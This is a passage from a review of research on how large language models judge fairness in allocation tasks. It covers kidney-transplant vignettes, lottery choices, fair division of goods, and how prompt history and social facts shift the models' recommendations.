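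One of the 14 pairs happens to test the drinking-first rule, with a 90-year-old who does not drink competing against a 32-year-old who has two drinks a day. Llama 3.3 and Gemini 2.0 Flash both chose the 32-year-old in all 60 runs. These models therefore weigh drinking against age, and the drinking-first pattern holds only for gaps of certain sizes.

The models' priorities also depend on whether their earlier answers are in the prompt. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Haiku put drinking before age when they had the chat history, but put age first when they didn't. Without the history, Llama 3.3 lost its drinking-first rule and Gemini 1.5 Pro lost its slight preference for younger patients. When choosing between a young heavy drinker and an old light drinker in the same health, these two models picked whichever was labelled Patient A. A hospital that submitted one case at a time would be using the models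 without history, so the rankings in the table would be a poor guide to the choices they would make.

Models and people also agreed on easy cases and disagreed on hard ones when the pairs of patients were described with other facts. When one patient was better in every respect, more than 90% of people usually chose that patient, and so did the models. When the facts favoured different patients, most models often chose the patient whom most people did not. The models gave more weight to the years of life a patient would gain and the hours the patient could work after the transplant, while people gave more weight to time on the waiting list and to obesity. Giving weight to extra years of life is outcome-oriented, which fits the earlier finding that seven of eight models were outcome-oriented when they saw only risk labels for homeless households.

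Dickerson and colleagues tested whether examples in a prompt could make a model adopt another person's priorities. They gave eight models 20 past decisions by one person and asked them to predict that person's next 20, repeating this for 132 people. The examples raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy from 58% to 64% but lowered GPT-4o's from 61% to 57%. A small decision tree, a simple statistical model fitted to the same 20 decisions, reached 77%. The examples therefore contained enough information about the person's priorities to allow better predictions, but the language models made little use of it.

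### An offered coin flip

Every answer so far had to pick one of the two patients. A third option is to allocate the kidney by lottery. Choosing a lottery can express the value judgement that no difference between the patients is a good enough reason to prefer one, but people may also want a coin flip because they cannot decide.

Dickerson and colleagues repeated the 14 pairs with "Flip a coin" as a third answer. People chose it across most of the pairs, but the models hardly used it. Even Claude 3.5 Haiku, which chose it most often, did so much less than people. The researchers then replaced the coin flip with other options for not choosing: that both patients deserve the kidney, that neither does, that they are too similar, or that the decision requires more information. Models still rarely declined to choose, although the wording made some difference for Claude and Gemini 2.0 Flash.

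Three models made isolated exceptions when they had no chat history. Gemini 1.5 Pro always flipped the coin for two pairs of patients who differed only in drinking, and DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3.3 each did so for one. Some smaller models also began to choose the coin after the researchers trained them on human decisions.

### Two patients who differ only in past behaviour

Hosseini, Khanna and Pierce, three of the same researchers, later obtained nearly the opposite result in *The Judgment-Consequence Gap* (2026). They tested 12 models, seven of them both with and without a reasoning mode, in which the model works through the problem in writing before it answers, for a total of 19 configurations. Two patients again need one kidney, but here they are identical except that Patient B used to drink heavily, smoke or abuse drugs. Patient B has stopped, is unlikely to relapse, and has the same prospect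 of recovery and life expectancy as Patient A. The model can choose Patient A, choose Patient B or "decide randomly".

The models chose the lottery in 82.6% of trials. In an earlier study with the same vignettes, 67.6% of people chose Patient A and 3.2% chose Patient B, which leaves about 29% for the lottery. People made moderate use of the lottery in both kidney experiments, while models almost never used it in the first and used it most of the time in the second.

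In a companion vignette, the models held Patient B about as responsible for the behaviour as people did, with ratings of 4.43 and 4.42 on a five-point scale. But the models agreed more strongly that it would be unfair to decide on the basis of the behaviour, averaging 5.6 on a seven-point scale, compared with 3.9 for people. This is the gap in the paper's title. The models' two judgements are consistent, because someone can hold a patient responsible for an illness and still believe that treatment should not depend on blame.

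Hosseini and colleagues also examined the explanations that five reasoning configurations wrote before answering. In 97% of the cases where a model rated Patient B highly responsible and still chose the lottery, the explanation mentioned that responsibility and then cited fairness. The models are therefore unlikely to have overlooked it. The explanations are weaker evidence of why the models chose the lottery, because a program sorted them by keywords and almost any defence of a lottery will mention fairness.

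Some models depart from the pattern. Llama 4 Scout favoured Patient A more strongly than people did, choosing that patient almost every time and never choosing the lottery. GPT-5.4 mini came closest to the human answers overall, but it gave the kidney to Patient B in about 20% of trials.

### Why the two studies disagree

The studies differ in several ways at once, and only some of the differences have a test of their own.

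| | Dickerson and colleagues | Hosseini and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Nine, from 2024 and 2025 | Twelve, mostly from 2025 and 2026 |
| Differences between patients | Age, drinking, dependents | Past drinking, smoking or drug use |
| Recovery and life expectancy | Not stated for each patient | Stated to be equal |
| Third answer | "Flip a coin", then four other wordings | "Decide randomly", then three other wordings |
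| Other questions in the prompt | None | Ratings of fairness, responsibility and fault |
| Use of the third answer | Rare | 82.6% of trials |

The wording of the third answer explains little of why models choose it. Hosseini and colleagues reran their vignettes on five models, changing the label on that answer. The models chose it in 79% of trials when it was labelled "decide randomly", 78% when it was "leave it to chance" and 74% when it was "flip a coin". They still chose it in 59% of trials when it was "decline to choose", which does not promise the patients equal chances. Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite chose the third answer every time, whatever its label.

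The surrounding questions matter more, but they don't fully explain the difference either. A model that has just been asked about fairness, or has seen a series of similar cases, may be more inclined to treat patients equally. When the researchers asked each question separately, without any history, the share of random choices fell from 83% to 64%, which was still far higher than in the earlier study.

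The remaining possible explanations are the models and the vignettes, and Hosseini and colleagues favour the vignettes. In their view, age, dependents and general health give a model a legitimate reason to prefer one patient, whereas past behaviour alone does not. If this is right, the models should also have flipped the coin for the three of the 14 pairs in the earlier study that differ only in drinking, but they seldom did and usually chose the lighter drinker.

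The statement about equal prospects could explain this. In the earlier pairs, a model could favour the lighter drinker on the assumption that this patient would live longer with the new kidney. The later vignette rules out that assumption. A version about hip surgery, where smoking raises the risk of infection and slow healing, gives this explanation some support. Claude Haiku 4.5 without reasoning chose the lottery in every kidney trial involving smoking but gave the hip surgery to the non-smoker in 85% of trials. DeepSeek-V4-Pro without reasoning chose the non-smoker in 33% of the kidney trials and 73% of the hip surgery trials. Most other models hardly changed, so the overall difference between the medical settings was not statistically significant.

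Newer models may also be more likely to choose a lottery whatever the vignette. Only Llama 3.3 70B was tested in both studies, so almost every comparison between the vignettes also compares different models. Separating the effect of the model from that of the vignette would require giving the newer models the old drinking-only pairs, with a coin flip as an option, and giving the older models the new vignettes. Adding and removing the sentence about equal prospects would then show whether that sentence leads models to choose a lottery instead of a patient. Neither study ran these tests.

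The household experiments also forced a choice, and an outcome score cannot record a decision to draw lots. A model that would draw lots given the option can still score near 0 or 100 if it always breaks the tie the same way.

### What the patient knew

The kidney vignettes also vary what the patients knew when they chose how to live, while keeping everything else about them the same. In one condition, both patients knew that the behaviour could cause kidney failure. In another, they did not know but could easily have found out, and in another, they neither knew nor had easy access to the information.

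Models chose Patient A in 24.2% of trials when the patients had known of the risk and in 7.5% when they had no access to the information. The models' agreement that Patient B was responsible for the kidney failure also fell, from 5.1 to 2.1 on the seven-point scale, and their agreement that losing the kidney was Patient B's own fault fell from 3.8 to 1.5. The human averages for the same questions varied by less than 0.7 across the three conditions, and the original study found no significant differences among them.

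Access to information about the risk affected the models' ratings more than knowledge of it. Models rated patients who could easily have found out about the risk much like those who had known. Hosseini and colleagues also added conditions in which a person or an AI system had wrongly told the patients that the behaviour was safe. The models treated these patients almost like those without access to the information, and the source of the bad advice made little difference.

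Hosseini and colleagues connect this with informed consent, the principle in medical ethics that a choice binds someone only if they understood it. Because good health information is unequally distributed, a model that behaves this way could in practice be more lenient towards patients from poorly informed communities. Some people would regard that as fair, while others would call it irrelevant to who needs a kidney now.

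The fall from 24.2% to 7.5% is an average and does not describe a typical model. Ten of the 19 configurations chose Patient A in no more than 5% of kidney trials overall, so their rates could not fall much. If those rates did not change at all, the other nine must have fallen by about 35 percentage points on average. A fact about a patient can therefore decide the outcome with one model but have no effect on another that always draws lots.

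### Reasoning and non-reasoning models

Reasoning models chose Patient A in 9.4% of trials, compared with 24.7% for non-reasoning models. The two groups contain different models, so the gap may not be due to reasoning alone. Llama 4 Scout, one of the 11 non-reasoning configurations, almost always chose Patient A and accounts for about nine of the 24.7 percentage points. Without it, the non-reasoning average would be about 17%.

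The seven models that ran both with and without reasoning give a better comparison. Switching reasoning on raised their share of random choices from 81.5% to 88.0%. Most of the change came from DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose choices of Patient A fell from 33% to 2%, and GPT-5.4 mini, whose choices of Patient A fell from 59% to 46%. The other five models almost never chose Patient A in either mode.

With reasoning switched on, the seven models also rated Patient B as more responsible for the disease (by 0.36 points out of five) and for missing out on the transplant (by 0.56 points). Hosseini and colleagues conclude that reasoning widens the gap between judgement and consequence, and that the gap reflects a stable commitment to fair procedure. The ratings support the first conclusion for most of the models, but the evidence that reasoning makes models allocate by lottery more often comes from two models.

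The non-reasoning models were also more affected by what the patient knew, at least in absolute terms. Their choices of Patient A fell by about two thirds when the patient lacked access to the information. The paper reports this fall as 37.4% to 12.6% in the main text but as 30.6% to 10.3% in the statistical appendix.

### Two audits and two measures of agreement

Two broader audits seem to disagree about how much the choice of model matters across many different cases, largely because they measure agreement differently. *Rare Diseases, Common Dilemmas* found that all 11 models put justice first and that the choice of model made almost no difference to which value took priority. The second audit found that models gave conflicting answers on nearly half its cases.

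The rare-disease audit gave each model 208 dilemmas and used Cramér's V to measure how much the values chosen varied with the model. V is 0 when all models choose each value at the same rate, and 1 when the values chosen differ as much as possible from model to model. It was 0.067, which is negligible, but V compares only each model's totals. Suppose two models face the same 100 dilemmas between justice and autonomy. One chooses justice in the first 50 and autonomy in the rest, and the other does the reverse. V is 0 because each chose justice 50 times, even though they disagree on every dilemma.

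The same audit reports a V of 0.504 for the type of decision-maker and concludes that models defer to authority, favouring justice when a committee decides and autonomy when an individual does. The dilemmas were not designed to test this, because the rest of the story varied along with the decision-maker. The audit's counts imply that, of the 119 dilemmas with a justice option and a clear decision-maker, 108 involved a committee, nine a medical team and two an individual. Models therefore rarely had the option of choosing justice when an individual decided. A fair test would change only the decision-maker in each dilemma.

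The label "justice" also covers different priorities. Most of the justice-oriented choices favoured distributing resources equally, and fewer favoured people in greatest need or people with poor access to care. A model that ranks justice first in this audit may therefore still not prioritise the sickest patient.

In *Variation in Medical Ethics Recommendations Across Large Language Models*, Mitsuyama, Watanabe and colleagues (2026) measured how much models agreed on individual cases. They wrote 60 cases, typically 18 words long, on clinical practice, technology, research and public health. Only some concern scarce goods. Each case ends with a yes-or-no question about a proposed action, and each of five models was asked it three times. Claude Sonnet 4.5 refused to answer one case in all three runs, which left 59 for the comparison.

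Any two models gave the same answer 79% of the time on average. Some of that agreement would occur by chance, because all the models said no more often than yes. Fleiss' kappa, a standard correction, is

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement)

The models answered yes in about 36.5% of cases, so two unrelated sets of answers with that rate would agree about 54% of the time (0.365² + 0.635²). Correcting the observed agreement of 79% for chance gives κ = (0.79 − 0.54) ÷ (1 − 0.54), or about 0.55, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. For individual pairs of models, a closely related measure ranged from 0.23 to 0.83.

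All five models gave the same answer in 32 of the 59 cases. Much of the disagreement came from Llama-3-8B, a small model from 2024 that answered yes only 17% of the time and was the only model to give a different answer in 13 cases. The other four (GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and DeepSeek-R1) all gave the same answer in 45 cases, or 76%.

These four models said yes between 39% and 44% of the time, and Mitsuyama and colleagues found no significant difference among those rates. But the models disagreed on 14 of the 59 cases, which can't be seen from the overall rates. Chance variation between runs is unlikely to explain most of this disagreement, since each model gave the same answer in all three runs on at least 85% of cases.

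Models can give the same answer for different reasons. Mitsuyama and colleagues compared the models' explanations for seven of the cases in which all five said no, and in two of them the main justifications differed materially. If a new fact removed one of those justifications, some models might change their answer and others might not.

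## Dividing goods when more is known about bundles and preferences

A donor kidney can go to only one patient, but an inheritance or a box of relief supplies contains several goods, so everyone can receive something, and people may want different things. A prompt about such a division can also include each person's bundle (the goods that person gets) and how much each person values every good.

### Criteria for judging a division

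Researchers who study fair division usually assign a number to each good for how much each person values it, and assume that a bundle is worth the sum of its goods. In the table, *v*<sub>i</sub>(*S*) is the value of bundle *S* to person *i*, *A*<sub>i</sub> is the bundle that person *i* receives, and *n* is the number of people. *Bridging Theory and Perception in Fair Division* (Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, 2025) sets out which fairness criteria can always be met when every good has to go to someone.

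| Criterion | What it requires | Always possible? |
|---|---|---|
| Highest total welfare | the largest possible sum of *v*<sub>i</sub>(*A*<sub>i</sub>) over all people | yes |
| Envy-freeness | *v*<sub>i</sub>(*A*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ *v*<sub>i</sub>(*A*<sub>j</sub>) for every pair of people | no |
| Envy-freeness up to one good | the same, after removing some one good from *A*<sub>j</sub> | yes |
| Proportionality | *v*<sub>i</sub>(*A*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ *v*<sub>i</sub>(all goods) ÷ *n* for every person | no |
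| Maximin share | *v*<sub>i</sub>(*A*<sub>i</sub>) ≥ person *i*'s maximin share, for every person | no |

A person's maximin share is the most value they can guarantee themselves if they split the goods into *n* bundles and choose last. They will be left with the worst bundle, so their best plan is to make that bundle as valuable as possible.

These criteria are little help in choosing which of two patients should receive a single kidney. Either choice leaves one patient envying the other, yet is envy-free up to one good, because removing the kidney leaves nothing to envy. With several goods, the criteria can favour different divisions. *Distributive Fairness in Large Language Models* (Hosseini and Khanna, 2025) includes an example, a problem that gives three people's values for four goods.

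| | Good A | Good B | Good C | Good D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person 1 | 5 | 47 | 45 | 3 |
| Person 2 | 45 | 5 | 48 | 2 |
| Person 3 | 23 | 25 | 32 | 20 |

Under the principle of greatest increase, each good goes to whoever values it most, which maximizes total welfare. Here are three possible divisions, with the value of each bundle to its owner in brackets.

| Division | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Total |
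|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total | B (47) | A and C (93) | D (20) | 160 |
| Envy-free | B (47) | C (48) | A and D (43) | 138 |
| Equal | C (45) | A (45) | B and D (45) | 135 |

In the highest-total division, Person 3 values their own bundle at 20 and Person 2's at 55. Without good C, Person 2's bundle would still be worth 23 to Person 3, so the division narrowly fails even envy-freeness up to one good. It also fails proportionality, which requires at least 33.3 for each person, and gives Person 3 less than their maximin share of 25 (from splitting the goods into {A, D}, {B} and {C}). Moving good A from Person 2 to Person 3 removes all envy but lowers the total by 22, because Person 2 values A that much more than Person 3 does.

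The equal division is not envy-free either. Person 1 would rather have B and D, and Person 2 would rather have C.

### Proposing a division and picking one from a menu

Hosseini and Khanna gave this problem and nine others from an earlier questionnaire to GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 70B, and asked for the fairest division in 100 runs per problem. On the problem above, Claude proposed the envy-free division in 77% of runs. GPT-4o also proposed it most often, in 29% of runs. Llama and Gemini most often proposed the division with the highest total, in 62% and 36% of runs respectively. Among people, 26% proposed the envy-free division, 26% the equal division, and only 9% the one with the highest total.

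Claude's apparent commitment to envy-freeness depended on the order in which the prompt listed the people and goods. Reordering the people reduced the share of envy-free answers from 77% to 4%, but reordering the goods as well brought it back to 76%.

Across all ten problems, the four models proposed the most equal division in only 7% to 9% of answers, compared with 31% for people. But when the models chose from a menu of four or five ready-made divisions, they differed. GPT-4o picked the perfectly equal division in more than 60% of runs on each of five problems, and Claude picked it in more than 70% on four of those five. Gemini and Llama picked it in less than 2% of runs overall.

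The models differed in the same way when the menu had no equal option. In the four-good problem, the gap between the best-off and worst-off person ranged from 20 to 72 across the options. GPT-4o chose the option with the smallest gap in 89% of runs and Claude in 73%, while Gemini chose the one with the largest gap in 93% and Llama in 73%.

A likely reason for the change in GPT-4o and Claude is that equal divisions are hard to find. Each of the four goods can go to one of three people or to nobody, which gives 4<sup>4</sup> = 256 possible divisions. According to Hosseini and Khanna, the models' explanations describe handing out goods one by one to people who value them highly, a method that seldom produces equality. Choosing from a menu requires no search, so these two models' menu choices are probably better evidence of what they favour than their proposals. Gemini and Llama ignored equal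 divisions even when the menu included them.

The word "fair" also affects the models' answers. When the researchers asked instead for the "most desirable" division or simply for "an allocation", all four models most often chose the division with the highest total on the problems tested. Telling a model that it cares about equality had little effect on most of them. Only GPT-4o then proposed equal divisions more than rarely, in about 17% of answers.

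### Total welfare under an instruction to be fair

Ten hand-picked problems may not be typical. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah (2026), in *Fairness Perceptions of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro on large numbers of random problems, usually with five people and 15 goods. The prompt asked for a fair division without defining fairness, and the researchers scored each answer in two ways:

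welfare score = total welfare ÷ highest possible total welfare

envy score = the largest α, up to 1, for which every person's bundle is worth at least α times any other bundle with one good removed

An envy score of 100% means that the division is envy-free up to one good. In the four-good problem, the highest-total division has a welfare score of 100% and an envy score of 87% (20 ÷ 23). The envy-free division has a welfare score of 86% and an envy score of 100%.

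| Average score | Envy score | Welfare score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35% | 92% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 36% | 94% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 17% | 94% |
| Standard algorithm | 100% | 86% |

The algorithm maximises the product of the values people place on their shares, rather than the sum, so its divisions are always envy-free up to one good. Compared with the algorithm, the models scored only six to eight points higher on welfare and lost most of the envy score.

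The three models also followed the same trend when Cookson and colleagues sharpened the conflict between avoiding envy and maximising welfare by letting some people report larger values than others, up to a range of 10 to 90 per good on average. Maximising the total then means giving most goods to the people with the largest numbers. As the range widened, the models' envy scores fell quickly while their welfare scores stayed high, whereas the algorithm's welfare scores fell. The researchers suggest that these shared patterns come from overlapping training data and may persist in later models.

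However, how similar the models look depends on the problems. Cookson, Ebadian and Shah drew every value at random from 0 to 10 in *Don't Try This at Home*, an earlier version of the study. On those problems, Claude did clearly better than GPT-4o and Gemini on both envy and welfare. Even in the later version, Gemini's average envy score was only half that of the other two.

Cookson and colleagues then varied the prompt. Describing the goods as heirlooms for siblings or machines for company teams made little difference. Listing values good by good, instead of person by person, raised welfare and lowered the envy scores for Claude and Gemini but left GPT-4o almost unchanged. This layout may make it easier to see who values each good most. The paper's introduction says that Claude and Gemini became fairer, but the same sentence appears in the earlier version, which used different data.

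Changing the goal had a larger effect. When the prompt defined envy-freeness up to one good and asked for it by name, all three models' envy scores were higher but still fell as the conflict grew. When the researchers stated the same requirement as a mathematics problem, with no mention of fairness or of allocating goods, GPT-4o's and Gemini's envy scores held steady as the conflict grew, but Claude continued to favour welfare, as all three models had by default.

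Some of that default may come from the answer format. The prompt required a list that matched each good to a person, with no reasoning. Hosseini and Khanna first let models answer their ten problems freely, then tested a similar requirement. The requirement changed the most common division in three problems for GPT-4o and seven for Claude, and it often pushed models towards giving each good to whoever valued it most. Models might show less concern for total welfare if they were allowed to reason first.

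### What a recipient can see

In these experiments the model divides goods among other people, but *Fair Like Us?* makes it one of the recipients. In the prompt, the model is one of four pirates sharing ten items. It is given a bundle and asked for its view. The five versions of the prompt, which the researchers call treatments, differ in the information shown to the model and the question it is asked.

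| Treatment | Bundles shown | Values shown | Question |
|---|---|---|---|
| T1 | own bundle, with the rest as one lot | own | Is your share acceptable? |
| T2 | everyone's | own | Is your share acceptable? |
| T3 | everyone's | own | Keep your bundle or swap? |
| T4 | everyone's | own, and how others value their own bundle and yours | Is your share acceptable? |
| T5 | everyone's | as in T4 | Keep your bundle or swap? |

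A recipient that sees only its own bundle cannot tell whether another bundle is worth more. In one T1 prompt, the recipient's share is worth $73 out of $236, which is more than a quarter ($59), so it meets the recipient's proportional standard. The other three bundles are worth $163 together, and one of them could be worth $100 without the recipient knowing.

The human answers come from the survey by Hosseini, Kavner and colleagues, in which 150 people on Mechanical Turk, 30 per treatment, each judged ten divisions. Each model answered the same questions in the same order, with its earlier answers kept in its context. The researchers counted "yes" to the first question, or keeping the bundle in the second, as judging the division fair.

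The next table gives the percentage of divisions judged fair, with statistically significant changes in bold. The column on bundles compares T1 with T2, using only the types of division that appear in both. The column on values compares T2 and T3 with T4 and T5.

| | Own bundle → all bundles | Own values → others' values too |
|---|---|---|
| People | 80 → 86 | **58 → 47** |
| Phi-4 14B | **36 → 69** | **50 → 39** |
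| Gemma 3 27B | **4 → 43** | 38 → 33 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | **33 → 45** | **40 → 29** |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 77 → 73 | **55 → 40** |
| DeepSeek-R1 | **33 → 14** | **27 → 44** |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | **34 → 19** | 30 → 25 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | **33 → 19** | 30 → 26 |

When the prompt showed everyone's bundles, Phi-4, Gemma and Gemini Flash became more likely to accept a division, while the three most advanced reasoning models became less likely to. Gemma's acceptance rate rose by 39 percentage points and DeepSeek-R1's fell by 19, a difference of 58 points between the two changes.

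The reasoning models seem to have switched from checking whether a share was proportional to checking whether someone else had more. A third of the T1 divisions in this comparison were proportional, and these models accepted about a third of the divisions. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted all 60 proportional shares and only one of the 120 others. When the prompt showed the other bundles, it also rejected many proportional shares, apparently because someone else had more. It is less clear why the other models became more accepting. T1 presents the rest of the treasure as a single lot, which may make one share look small.

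The reasoning that DeepSeek-R1, its distilled 70B version and Phi-4 wrote before answering gives some support to this account. Another language model labelled the main criterion in each response. In T1, 75% to 100% of responses relied mainly on proportionality. In T4, where the recipient could see all bundles and others' values, 56% to 95% relied mainly on envy-freeness. When the models were asked about swapping, most responses to divisions that were not envy-free considered only the model's own gain.

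### DeepSeek-R1 and the meaning of "fair"

DeepSeek-R1 was the only model that judged more divisions fair after seeing other people's values. The published averages imply that its rate rose by more than 25 points on the swap question, but by at most about 5 points on the question about whether its own share was acceptable.

When answering the swap question, a recipient may keep a bundle because it seems fair or because a swap would hurt someone else. In T5, where the recipient could see how a swap would affect the other person, DeepSeek-R1 took 35% of the opportunities to gain at another's expense. People took 72%, and Phi-4, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra took 99%. DeepSeek-R1 therefore probably kept many bundles to avoid harming others, which the scoring counted as satisfaction with the division.

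The models were more alike on other kinds of swap. Each took at least 80% of the swaps that left both sides at least as well off, while people took 48%. People gave up value to benefit another pirate in 17% of the cases where they could, Gemma did so in 2%, and the other models never did.

Models were less likely to approve of their share when the question asked whether it was "fair" instead of "acceptable", although the advanced reasoning models changed less. Approval also fell when the question asked about the whole "allocation" instead of "your share". A model can accept a share that it would not call fair, so studies that word the question differently measure slightly different judgements.

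### The same ranking with different thresholds

*Fair Like Us?* also compared approval across criteria. To distinguish the criteria, it used maximin-share divisions that gave the recipient less than a quarter of the total value, and "up to one good" divisions in which the recipient envied someone.

| Percentage judged fair | Envy-free | Proportional | Envy-free up to one good | Maximin share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
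| People | 81 | 66 | 39 | 46 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill 70B | 82 | 58 | 34 | 42 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 94 | 53 | 12 | 10 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96 | 48 | 5 | 0.3 |
| GPT-5.6-Terra | 100 | 47 | 4 | 0.7 |

People and all seven models approved of envy-free divisions most often, then proportional ones, and approved of divisions meeting only weaker criteria much less often. As with the rare-disease dilemmas, the models differ more in their rates than in their rankings. Approval of maximin-share divisions, for example, ranges from under 1% to 42%. Envy-free and proportional divisions often do not exist, so a system that accepted only those could reject a compromise that the people it represents would accept.

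The distilled DeepSeek model's results are close to the human figures and differ from those of both its parent models, DeepSeek-R1 and Llama 3.3 70B. The distilled model was also the exception when the household prompts combined facts with risk labels.

Newer or more capable models did not match human answers more often. GPT-5.6-Terra, the most recent, matched individual human answers 61% of the time, compared with 67% for the much smaller Phi-4. Training Phi-4 on the human answers raised its agreement on acceptability questions, but only because it then answered yes to all of them.

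The ranking mostly stayed the same when the setting changed, but some individual approval rates changed. When refugees sharing disaster relief replaced the pirates, Phi-4's approval of proportional shares in T1 fell from 100% to 27%. Gemini 2.5 Flash became more lenient, and its approval of maximin-share divisions rose from 7% to 43%. Cookson and colleagues found almost no effect of context, but none of their settings involved people in need.

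### Allocating a hundred times in a row

An allocator who makes many decisions can make up for an unequal choice later. *Social Welfare Function Leaderboard* (Shi, Ma and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 models on sequences of about 100 allocations. Each model handed out question-answering and mathematics tasks one at a time to 12 smaller language models of varying ability. Each task represents a job opportunity, so a recipient with more tasks counts as better off.

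Fairness is 1 minus the Gini coefficient of the numbers of tasks received, so a fairness score of 1 means everyone received the same number. Efficiency is the number of tasks solved divided by the cost of the recipients' answers. The overall score is the product of the two, so a model cannot score well if it neglects either.

| Allocator | Rank | Score | Fairness | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
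| DeepSeek-V3-0324 | 1 | 30.1 | 0.59 | 54 |
| Kimi K2 | 3 | 28.5 | 0.64 | 48 |
| Hunyuan-TurboS | 4 | 28.1 | 0.45 | 69 |
| Grok 4 | 16 | 22.2 | 0.62 | 35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 19 | 18.7 | 0.44 | 47 |
| GPT-5 (high reasoning) | 20 | 18.0 | 0.42 | 44 |
| Random choice | – | 27.6 | 0.82 | 34 |
| Rule favouring equal numbers | – | 36.5 | 0.96 | 39 |
| Rule favouring the best record | – | 31.2 | 0.25 | 122 |

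All 20 models shared the tasks less equally than random choice would, which Shi and colleagues interpret as a strong preference for efficiency. The table only partly supports this, because GPT-5 had the lowest fairness of any model and was also less efficient than 18 of the other 19. A preference for efficiency cannot explain doing worse on both measures. Both simple rules also scored higher than every model, so the ranking reflects skill at the task as well as values.

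The prompt gives each recipient an initial public rating of its general ability, which helps to explain the poor results. Models that rank highly in ordinary chat comparisons tended to keep relying on those ratings, while the best allocators gave more weight to how recipients performed.

Changes to the instructions moved most models' fairness in the same direction. Limiting explanations to one sentence made allocations less equal, with DeepSeek-V3's fairness falling from 0.59 to 0.45. Threatening a penalty for inequality raised fairness in nine of the ten models tested, by amounts ranging from 0.02 for OpenAI's o3 to 0.23 for Claude Sonnet 4. The threat also raised DeepSeek-V3's overall score by 3.9 points, but it lowered Hunyuan-TurboS's by 1.8 because that model's efficiency fell sharply.

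Models also differ in how widely they spread money. *Social Policy of Large Language Models* (2026) asked four models to divide the social budgets of Spain and Germany among 12 areas of spending. The models' departures from real budgets followed a similar pattern in both countries, but the amounts differed significantly between models in almost every area. The models differed mainly in whether they concentrated the money in a few areas or spread it out. Claude, from an American company, and DeepSeek, from a Chinese one, gave the most similar budgets, and GPT-4o's differed most from the others.

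## Adding one social fact about each patient

A hospital might ask a model to compare two patients on their medical details, then add a note about their families and ask again. Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026), in *Same Facts, Different Updates*, tested how such a note affects recommendations from GPT-5.2, GPT-5-mini, DeepSeek V4 Flash and Kimi K2.5. The note states one social difference between the patients. Unlike the risk labels in the household experiments, it contains no prediction, and unlike a history of smoking, it does not suggest that either patient caused the illness. The researchers also varied whether the model could see its earlier answer.

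### One caregiver, from prompt to measure

In one of the test cases, the model advises a hospital that will treat two patients but can schedule only one of them first. Its instructions ask for advice that is "evidence-based, defensible, and focused on relevant clinical considerations". Both patients have the same early-stage condition, and successful treatment would give either of them about 20 QALYs. The chance of success is 85% for Person A and 82.5% for Person B, so the expected benefit is 17 QALYs for A and 16.5 for B. The difference is the clinical gap:

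clinical gap = 20 × (0.85 − 0.825) = 0.5 QALYs

The model writes a probability for each patient rather than naming one, and the patient with the higher probability counts as its recommendation. These probabilities are part of the written answer, unlike the token probabilities described earlier. A model that writes 0.55 for Person A in every answer is therefore counted as recommending Person A every time.

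Next comes the social contrast: "Additional information: Person A has no dependents. Person B is a primary caregiver." The medical facts stay the same, and the model gives its probabilities again. If *p*<sub>1</sub> is the probability it gave Person B before the addition and *p*<sub>2</sub> the probability afterwards, then

shift = *p*<sub>2</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>

As an invented example, suppose the model first gives Person B 0.45 and then 0.52. The shift is +0.07, and the run also counts as a flip because Person B went from 0.5 or below to above 0.5. A move from 0.20 to 0.45 would be a much larger shift but not a flip.

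In the same-conversation version, the model can see its first answer when it gives the second. In the fresh-conversation version, a new conversation contains the medical details and the added sentence, with no trace of the first answer. The first prompt is identical in both versions, so the average first answer should be too, and it cancels out of the comparison:

difference = (*p*<sub>same</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) − (*p*<sub>fresh</sub> − *p*<sub>1</sub>) = *p*<sub>same</sub> − *p*<sub>fresh</sub>

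If the invented model gave Person B 0.46 in a fresh conversation, the difference would be 0.06, even though the facts about the patients were the same both times.

GPT-5-mini's actual results show a much sharper contrast. The caregiver sentence raised the share of runs that recommended Person B by 81 percentage points in the same conversation and by 2.5 points in fresh conversations. A lower-income background raised it by 64 and 2.5 points respectively, and a minority background by 45 and 5.

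These pairs of figures may not cover the same cases. The same-conversation tests used two levels of severity and two clinical gaps, with 20 runs of each combination, and the percentages fit a total of 80 runs. According to the paper, the fresh-conversation tests used only the scheduling case with a gap of 0.5. GPT-5-mini reacted most strongly at low severity and with a small gap, so comparing the same cases would probably show a larger contrast.

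### Results by model

Gibson and colleagues estimated 32 differences, one for each pairing of the four models with the eight social facts, and gave each a 95% confidence interval. In the table, a positive difference means the model moved further towards Person B in the same conversation than in a fresh one.

| | Intervals excluding zero, out of 8 | Positive | Negative |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 5 | 5 | 0 |
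| GPT-5.2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 4 | 3 | 1 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| All four | 16 | 11 | 5 |

If the conversation made no difference, about 5% of the 32 intervals, or 1.6, would still exclude zero by chance. Sixteen did, so the effect is real for at least some of the models. The evidence for GPT-5.2 alone is weak, because two or more of a model's eight intervals would exclude zero about 6% of the time even if the conversation had no effect on it.

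DeepSeek mostly shows the opposite pattern to the other three models. The added fact usually helped Person B more in a fresh conversation, and Gibson and colleagues conclude that seeing its first answer tends to anchor DeepSeek. However, a negative difference does not always mean a weaker reaction, because some facts move models towards Person A. In those cases, it can mean that the model moved further towards Person A in the same conversation.

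Hosseini and colleagues found similarly mixed results when they asked 19 model configurations their questions about responsibility and fairness in fresh conversations. The answers differed significantly from the originals in 72% of 130 comparisons, but no model's answers shifted in the same direction on every question. On the seven-point questions, the average change was −0.04 points, while the average size of the changes, ignoring direction, was 0.56 points. The original conversation history also included other cases, so the model's own earlier answers were not the only difference between the original and fresh conversations.

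### Which facts matter most

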